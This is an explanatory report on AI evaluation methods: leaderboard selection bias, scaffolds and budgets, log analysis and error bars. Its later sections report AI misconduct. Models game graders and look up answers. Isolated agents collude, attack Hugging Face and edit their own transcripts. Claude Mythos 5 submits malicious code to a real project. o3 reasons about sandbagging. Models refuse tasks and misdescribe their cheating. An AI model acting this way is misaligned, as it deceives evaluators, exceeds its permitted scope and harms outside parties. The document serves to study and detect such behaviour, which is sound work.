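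Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To test the effect of picking the best score, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, although the paper elsewhere gives about 50 points for 20 variants.

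LMArena's operators disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any developer could test several variants, that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and that the two identical copies' scores differed by no more than chance would explain. By their analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrank toward zero as new votes came in.

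The operators are right about the two copies, but a developer free to publish the higher rating would still have gained four places by luck. The operators' estimate of how much luck can add is also the better one. The top-rated of 50 equally good variants is overrated by about 2.25 standard errors, so an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. For ten variants to produce a 100-point gain, their ratings would have to differ by far more than that, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like them.

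LMArena considers that kind of gain legitimate because the developer has found a better model. It is legitimate if the developer releases the same model and claims only that Arena's voters prefer it. Meta, however, entered a version customized to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also added the downloadable version to Arena as a separate entry.

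Developers also receive the requests that visitors send to their models, so more variants give them more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items that a language model grades, so the result may not apply to Arena itself.

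Some of the rules have since changed. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began marking the rating of a model tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes had come in. By late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also required developers who wanted an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model was the one they would release. Developers could still test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently, but the rules included neither.

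### Remedies for selective reporting

Preregistration means writing down the plan before the test and filing it where others can check the date. For the tax assistant, the plan would name the version, the questions, the number of trials, the measure and the results that the vendor will publish. Preregistration stops the vendor from choosing a flattering measure afterward, but the vendor could still run the test in secret before registering the plan.

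A developer can remove the effect of luck by choosing the best variant on one set of questions, then reporting its score on a set not used in the choice. With 27 equally good variants, this cuts the expected bias from 2 points to zero. Arena's wait for new votes works the same way, but it can't correct for a model that developers have tuned to voters' tastes.

Readers can judge a developer's best run if the developer discloses all of them. A score of 78% with a standard error of 1 point looks like good evidence that a model's true accuracy is above 76%, unless it was the highest of 27 scores. The organization that runs the test can enforce disclosure most easily, because it has a record of every submission. NIST's *AITE Overview* states that the program posts results for all submitted systems and names the organizations that submitted them. As long as AITE's data stay hidden, developers can't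 test their models on them privately first.

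## Giving the model a fair chance to succeed

A score can also be too low because the evaluator's setup kept the model from showing what it can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

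### Why the same model gets different scores

This software is called a scaffold, or harness, and it lets a model use tools and work through many steps. OpenAI had tested its effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, a technique called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

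Scaffolds also affect coding scores. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The wording of the prompt now matters less, at least on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on 198 science questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

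Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, so more effort didn't always help. With OpenAI's features it scored at least 96.7% at every level.

Several companies may host the same open model, and some do it badly. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short or rejected requests when traffic was heavy. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so all three levels performed the same. An evaluator who marks failed requests as wrong is partly testing the host. In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, solving one of 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that network and other errors interrupted eight of the 48 attempts. If the model had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%.

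Even the computer an agent runs on can change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with six limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Raising them further let the model use approaches that would otherwise have run out of memory. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set limits that shouldn't affect scores.

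### The International Network's procedure

An evaluator can't try every combination of settings, and if they try many, some will do well by luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addresses both problems in its July 2026 guide. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide covers automated tests of language models on existing benchmarks, though many of its practices also suit agents.

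The procedure for elicitation has five steps:

1. Divide the items into three sets that don't overlap, and write down how you allocated them.
2. Experiment by hand on an exploratory set of two to five items, reading the answers to see how the model behaves.
3. Try out prompts, reasoning effort and other settings on a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items.
4. Fix the settings, then run the model on the evaluation set, typically the remaining 20% to 30%. Nobody should look at these items before then.
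5. Keep a record of every setting tried, including the discarded ones, with the reason for each change and its effect.

The Network describes tuning on the final items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It inflates a score just as publishing the best of many model variants does. If a model would get 50% of questions right with any of ten prompts, and the evaluator tries all ten on the same 40 items, the best score will average about 62%, provided the chance errors are independent. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt after reading the model's mistakes can add to the bias, since a hint that fixes one question may be useless on others.

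The percentages are only a starting point, and the Network notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. If the tax assistant's evaluator has 2,000 questions and tunes on 80% of them, 400 remain for the final test, and a score of 84% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Tuning on 200 questions would probably be enough, and would cut the margin to 1.7 points. If a benchmark has only 50 items, an evaluation set of 10 to 15 makes each item worth 7 to 10 points, so it would be better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep all 50 for the final test.

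The Network seems too optimistic when it suggests using the exploratory set to check that a host is serving the model properly, by comparing the results with published scores. Five items can reveal only large faults. A model whose accuracy had dropped from 80% to 60% would still get at least four of the five right about a third of the time.

### How success rises with the budget

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarizes its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaks of test data, and report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. These techniques include prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticize one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques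 improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing would.

Much of AISI's work in 2026 concerned the token budget, which is the number of tokens (fragments of text) a model may read and write on an attempt. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with the security company Irregular, success on long tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would reach about 10% with 4 million tokens and 16% with 8 million.

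About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and at most $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks from other fields. The table shows the average gain in points from three changes: giving the model a larger budget than evaluators usually allow, letting it submit further answers, and replacing one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total budget.

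| Benchmark | Usual and larger budget, in tokens | Larger budget | More submissions | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
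| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The two large gains in the first column varied widely, and the FrontierMath figures are based on only 12 problems.

These figures are better evidence that a model can do something than that it usually does. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 points without it. A programmer can often get such feedback by running the code, but a customer of the tax assistant usually can't and would have to rely on a single answer.

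A small token budget hurts most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's security tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more, so progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the larger budget. A claim that models cannot do a day's work might therefore have reflected the budget the evaluator chose.

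More compute doesn't always help. AISI thinks it helps most where an agent can check its own work. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organizing scattered information, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did not clearly change its score (−1.0 point, 95% interval −3.0 to 0.7). Combining three runs by majority vote added half a point at three times the cost.

To find out whether a budget was large enough, an evaluator can check how steeply the score was rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues use the formula

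g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

where g is the gain in points that a tenfold larger budget would bring if the trend continued. They call growth weak if g is below 1. If a model scores 50% with 5 million tokens and 53% with 10 million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10. The 53% is then only a lower limit on what the model can do. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

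A flat curve is much better evidence for a "cannot" claim, although a different scaffold might still raise the curve. Epoch AI went further for models of GPT-5's generation. It pooled more than 120 runs of FrontierMath with different models and scaffolds, and estimated that fewer than 70% of the problems were within these models' reach. Newer models have done far better.

### How much of a known ability elicitation recovers

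Evaluators normally don't know what a model could do at its best, so they can't tell how much their methods have missed. Researchers get around this by training a model to hide an ability that they know it has. (Whether models underperform deliberately in ordinary tests is a separate question.)

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tried this with two versions of Mistral, a small open model. A "password-locked" model shows the ability only when the prompt contains a password. In a "circuit-broken" model, training has disrupted the internal processing to make the ability harder to recover. The table gives the percentage of right answers without the password.

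| Technique | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Broken, base | Broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the opening of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Put five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tune a small set of added numbers | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tune the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Adjust connections inside the network (the study's own method) | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

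No technique was best on all four models. The broken base model scored 27% when given five solved examples, less than half of what it scored when somebody wrote the first words of its answer. Fine-tuning did worse than either kind of prompting on the locked models, and its results varied a lot between runs.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a technique for recovering hidden abilities by editing a model's internal activity. The technique closed 99% and 94% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on two Mistral models, but only 44% on Google's Gemma-2-9B. All of these models are small, and an ability that nobody has tried to hide may be easier to bring out.

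### The same settings or the best settings

An evaluator comparing several models has to decide whether to use the same settings for all of them or find the best settings for each. Epoch AI uses consistent settings for the tests it runs itself, which supports the claim that one model is better than another under those conditions. This also avoids a common kind of unfairness that can arise when evaluators work harder on the model they know best.

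Using the same settings for every model can still favor some of them. ARC-AGI-3's standard harness is identical for all models, but it puts those that rely on their earlier reasoning at a disadvantage. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings it uses in its own products. That makes sense for predicting what customers will get, but a developer could also use this argument to justify whichever settings give its model the highest score.

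To test a claim about what a model can or cannot do, an evaluator needs to use the best settings they can find. The same applies to a claim that one model's best performance beats another's, provided that the evaluator has put similar effort into both models. Publishing clearly labelled results from both harnesses, as ARC Prize now does, is the best solution when the evaluator can afford it.

The budget needs the same care. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at a wide range of matching budgets. A buyer may care more about price. On one group of InfoOrgBench tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.2 points below GPT-6.1 Sol but used about a fifth as many tokens. The two systems may count tokens differently, however.

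### The two scores for o3

The best-known dispute over settings concerns OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% at the time, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then tested it and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

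The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI had used a prerelease version of the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, ARC Prize found that the released version did much worse than the preview on its puzzles. Business Ghana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may have had a more powerful scaffold and may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, rather than the 290 that Epoch AI used. Epoch AI's token budget was also small, and in November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold because models increasingly ran out.

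The published results don't show how much each difference contributed. Both scores may well be accurate. OpenAI's is evidence of what an early version of o3 could do with a lot of computing power, and Epoch AI's is better evidence of what customers could expect. OpenAI had published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch AI's, but the higher one got the attention. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark's development and had access to some of the problems, which made outsiders more suspicious.

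Such gaps don't seem typical. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with its own results for models from 2023 to 2025, and most agreed closely. But running a multiple-choice test involves far fewer settings than running an agent.

A similar confusion arose when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a security test from 5.5% to 11.5%. The company then considered changing the score back because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. A disclaimer on the launch page read, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort."

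### Settings to report with a score

A reader needs the following details to interpret a score or repeat the test:

- the exact model version, the date, the host, and whether customers can use that version
- the benchmark version, the number of items, and how the evaluator divided them
- the full prompts, including any solved examples
- the scaffold and its version, the tools, internet access, and what the model could remember between steps
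- the reasoning effort and randomness settings
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and money, which tokens count, and what happened when a model reached a limit
- the number of attempts and submissions, any feedback between them, and how they became one score
- for agents, the memory and processing power available, and whether the computer stopped a task that exceeded them
- whether the model's safeguards were on
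- how many requests failed for technical reasons, and how the evaluator scored them
- every setting tried during tuning, with its result
- for a "cannot" claim, the score at several budgets, including the largest.

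## Reading the logs for shortcuts, refusals and test awareness

Even when an evaluator reports all these settings, the score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. An agent that fixes a bug gets the same mark as one that finds the fix online, and a model that can't do a task gets the same mark as one that refuses to try. The evaluator has to read the logs to tell these cases apart. A log is the record of one attempt, including the instructions, any written reasoning, each use of a tool and its result, the error messages and the grader's decision.

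### A procedure for reading logs

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a procedure that researchers at AISI, CAISI and several other organizations worked out together. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, add some principles. Combined, their advice comes to six steps:

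1. Keep complete logs, with the model version, settings and score attached. Nobody can judge whether a model broke the rules from a log that leaves the rules out.
2. Read a sample by hand. It should include ordinary passes and failures, successes that took suspiciously few steps, failures on tasks easier than ones the model solved, and runs that hit an error or a limit.
3. Sort the problems into categories. Faults in the test, such as a missing tool, come first because they are easy to mistake for faults in the model.
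4. Build a scanner to search the remaining logs. This can be a keyword search or a language model with a rubric, which should quote the passage that supports each verdict.
5. Compare the scanner's verdicts with human labels, including on logs that it did not flag. The labelled logs should not be the ones used to refine the rubric.
6. Check how each category relates to the scores. If nearly all the shortcuts occurred in runs that failed anyway, they have barely inflated the score.

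A small random sample of logs can easily miss rare behavior. If 0.3% of logs contain a shortcut, a random sample of 100 has only a 26% chance of including one. A scanner can cover 10,000 logs, but if it catches all 30 shortcuts and wrongly flags 1% of the other logs, people will have to read about 130 flagged logs, fewer than a quarter of which contain a shortcut.

Dubois and colleagues tried their procedure on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, because a model had done unexpectedly badly on it. The logs showed that the model sometimes refused important steps or gave up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed some refusals, so the researchers used a language model as a classifier to sort the logs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The classifier chose the right category for 99% of 400 hand-labelled logs. That figure may be slightly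 too high, since one researcher labelled the logs alone. The team then refined one definition and retested the classifier on the same labels. The paper doesn't report what the tested model would have scored without the refusals.

Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers, and reported a score corrected for faulty tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had two language models review the logs, and checked each task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy and ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer. Without those tasks, the average chance of succeeding five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

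Almost all of this increase comes from the smaller number of tasks. The agents reliably solved the equivalent of 10.4 tasks out of 50 before the correction and 10 out of 25 after it. The corrected score could still be too high, because the researchers did not look for tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but the logs showed that customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules roughly four times as often.

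Judging whether a task is fair proved much harder than spotting a refusal. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. People also disagreed about which tasks were faulty. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and its verdicts differed from those of Kirgis and colleagues on 9.

A scan can find cases only in the logs it covers. In July 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no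 further cases of similar severity.

### Shortcuts raise scores

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the grader without doing the intended task. They searched CAISI's past logs for successes that models owed to cheating:

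| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The first three rates would hardly change a score, but if a model with the last rate scored 30%, about one in six of its successes would be false.

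Models attempt to cheat more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat on its security tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently try more often. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

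Asking a model about its attempts is not a reliable way to detect shortcuts. When AISI did this, the models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut.

Evaluators are partly to blame when models cheat. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its Cybench prompt had no rule against looking up the answers. CAISI has since clarified its rules and now runs coding tests offline. It also gives its scanners the intended solution, which made them much better at recognizing unintended ones.

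Whether a success achieved through a shortcut should count depends on the claim being tested. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, where the shortcut may not work. A programmer may be glad of an assistant that looks up an existing fix, but a score obtained that way is poor evidence that the assistant can fix a new bug.

Impossible tasks seem to encourage shortcuts. AISI's most striking case occurred in a test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. Tasks that were impossible by mistake also played a part in the incident that METR investigated in August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a security benchmark that OpenAI ran in July. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and looked for a way to pass anyway. About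 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated shared messages, and about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Evaluators can't treat the results of these runs as independent, because the agents shared what they had learned. The logs weren't fully reliable either. Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. Evaluators who rely on logs should record them somewhere the agents can't reach.

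### Refusals and broken tools lower scores

Kirgis and colleagues cite an AISI security evaluation that underestimated what models could do because the models refused to do the task. Some ended the task abruptly. Others stopped working on it without explanation, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

Faults in the test setup have the same effect. According to the same paper, tool errors account for more than half of the failures in many agent evaluations, and one team improved results on a security test by 10% just by installing missing software. Grading errors alone made Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one benchmark 16% too low and Claude Opus 4.5's score on another 17% too low.

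Evaluators should fix broken tools and rerun the test, but how they should count refusals depends on the claim. If the claim is about a product, a refusal counts as a failure because the customer doesn't get an answer. To find out what a model is able to do, evaluators may switch off its safeguards. AISI did this in its security tests, and also allowed internet access, to measure the models' maximum capability.

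### Test awareness can move results either way

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is probably testing it. A model may behave better because it suspects someone is watching, which makes the results of a safety test look too good, or worse because it believes nothing in the test is real. Evaluators sometimes reveal the test themselves. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages included a folder name containing the word "benchmark".

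The simplest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made such comments about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and changes in how they were worded, so the count can rise without much change in awareness.

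The count also leaves out awareness that a model doesn't express, which researchers look for signs of in the model's internal activity. Failure First, a website that analyzed the same assessment, puts the figure for Mythos Preview at about 29%. That isn't comparable to the 30%, which is an increase over an older model rather than a level. Both figures date from spring 2026, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

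The clearest dispute over how test awareness affects results concerns Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI security test in July 2026, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, although no harm resulted. When AISI (2026) later replayed the scenario in simulation with several models, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often generated text saying they were being tested.

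XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations fit the results. Comparing runs in which a model mentions testing with runs in which it doesn't wouldn't settle the matter, because a model may be aware of the test without mentioning it, and the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. Evaluators need experiments that change whether the model believes it is being tested and keep the rest of the task the same.

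AISI tried something close to this with Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper concludes that evaluators should treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

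That seems right, because the experiment gives little support to the excuse that the model attacked only because it thought nobody was real. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than its predecessors at recognizing tests, and that Anthropic's researchers concluded its better behavior under observation wasn't malicious. But even if the motive is harmless, the test is no better a guide to what the model does when it thinks nobody is watching.

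Test awareness is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model that recognizes it is being tested and does its best still shows what it can do.

### Deliberate underperformance lowers scores

A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research, a safety organization, in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on science questions and should deliberately get some wrong. In other cases, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so considering it did not change its score.

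These are individual transcripts from a 2025 model, and they don't show how often sandbagging happens or how much it lowers scores. Evaluators can see it in the logs only if the model writes down its intention, and AISI's findings on cheating suggest that models often don't. A model that fails easy items after solving hard ones is worth investigating. The evaluator can then try the elicitation techniques that researchers have tested on models with hidden abilities, although none fully recovers those abilities.

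### Reporting scores with and without affected runs

How evaluators treat affected runs can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. METR (2026) found this when it estimated the 50% time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software.

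| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so that figure is not a neutral compromise. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied instead on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

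CAISI suggests discarding runs with cheating if they are rare, and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. It is safer to publish the score under each method, along with the original score and the number of runs in each category. The evaluator should define the categories before seeing the scores. If the scores would lead to different decisions, the evaluator should fix the test and repeat the affected runs.

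Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks once each, and the grader accepts 130. The logs show that 20 of these successes were shortcuts. Among the failures, 12 were refusals and 8 were due to broken tools.

| Treatment | Successes | Runs counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As graded | 130 | 200 | 65% |
| All affected runs counted as failures | 110 | 200 | 55% |
| All affected runs left out | 110 | 160 | 69% |

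The evaluator closes the shortcuts, repairs the tools and repeats those 28 runs, and the agent succeeds in 14 of them. It now has 124 successes in 200 runs, or 62%, which is the figure to use for a claim about what customers will get. For a claim about what the model can do, the evaluator could leave out the 12 refusals, which gives 66%, or repeat them with the safeguards off.

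## Computing how uncertain a score is

The agent's 62% is an estimate from one set of 200 tasks. It would probably have come out a little higher or lower on another set, or on another run of the same set. How far off it could be depends on what it is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's average success rate on the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its average success rate on all items like them, including ones nobody has written yet.

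### Two standard errors

A score varies by chance for two reasons. A model can get an item right on one trial and wrong on the next, and a different sample of items might have been easier or harder. Evaluators need a number for each:

- W, the within-item variance, measures how much results vary between trials at the same item. If the model's chance of getting an item right is p, one trial has a variance of p(1 − p). W is the average of this over the items.
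- B, the between-item variance, measures how much p itself varies from item to item.

Averaging K independent trials at each of n items divides the within-item part by both n and K. If the items are fixed, nothing else is left to chance:

standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W / (nK))

For generalized accuracy, the items are themselves a random sample, which adds B/n to the variance:

standard error of generalized accuracy = √((B + W/K) / n)

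A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Suppose a model scores 90% on 198 items, the size of the science test GPQA-Diamond, with B = 0.06 and W = 0.03.

| Trials per item | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.4 points |

After five trials per item, the developer can claim that the model gets 90% of these 198 questions right on average, give or take 1.1 points. For a claim about science questions of this kind in general, the margin is 3.6 points. Even that is probably too small, because it is valid only if the questions are a random sample of all such questions, and few benchmark developers choose questions at random.

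Extra trials per question do little to narrow the margin for generalized accuracy because they don't change B. Asking 990 different questions once each would cut that margin to 1.9 points, using the same number of answers as asking 198 questions five times each.

Most people who read a score care about generalized accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two exceptions: a driving-theory test whose questions are all public, and an important open problem that somebody wants solved.

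Evaluators often attach a margin of error to the wrong claim. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench for the opposite mistake of reporting intervals that cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks. Treating 990 answers to 198 questions as independent gives a margin of 1.9 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalized accuracy.

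Separating W from B takes at least two trials per item. If the model passes an item on four trials out of five, the estimated variance for that item is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4, or 0.20, where the 5/4 corrects for the small number of trials. W is the average of these estimates. B is the variance of the items' average scores, minus W/K. Some evaluators compare only the total scores of the five runs, but in Wang's simulation of 100 coin-flip questions, estimates made that way had about 500 times the variance of estimates made item by item.

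Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, can reduce W. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. For example, if a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. W falls to zero, but B triples to 1/4, and running more trials per question can't reduce B. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself.

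### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues also try out generalized linear mixed models, or GLMMs, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. The simplest version is close to the Rasch model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b, where b follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

As before, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The formula is "mixed" because θ is a fixed number for each model while b is a random draw for each item. Treating difficulty as random allows conclusions about items outside the benchmark, since generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole distribution of difficulties. For example, a model with θ = 3 gets an item of average difficulty right 95% of the time, but if σ is 2, its generalized accuracy is about 87%.

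NIST fitted the mixed models to data from 22 leading AI models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test. The mixed models gave nearly the same scores as plain averages, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They also estimated each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 AI models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned, so either different questions are hard for people and for AI models, or the labels are wrong.

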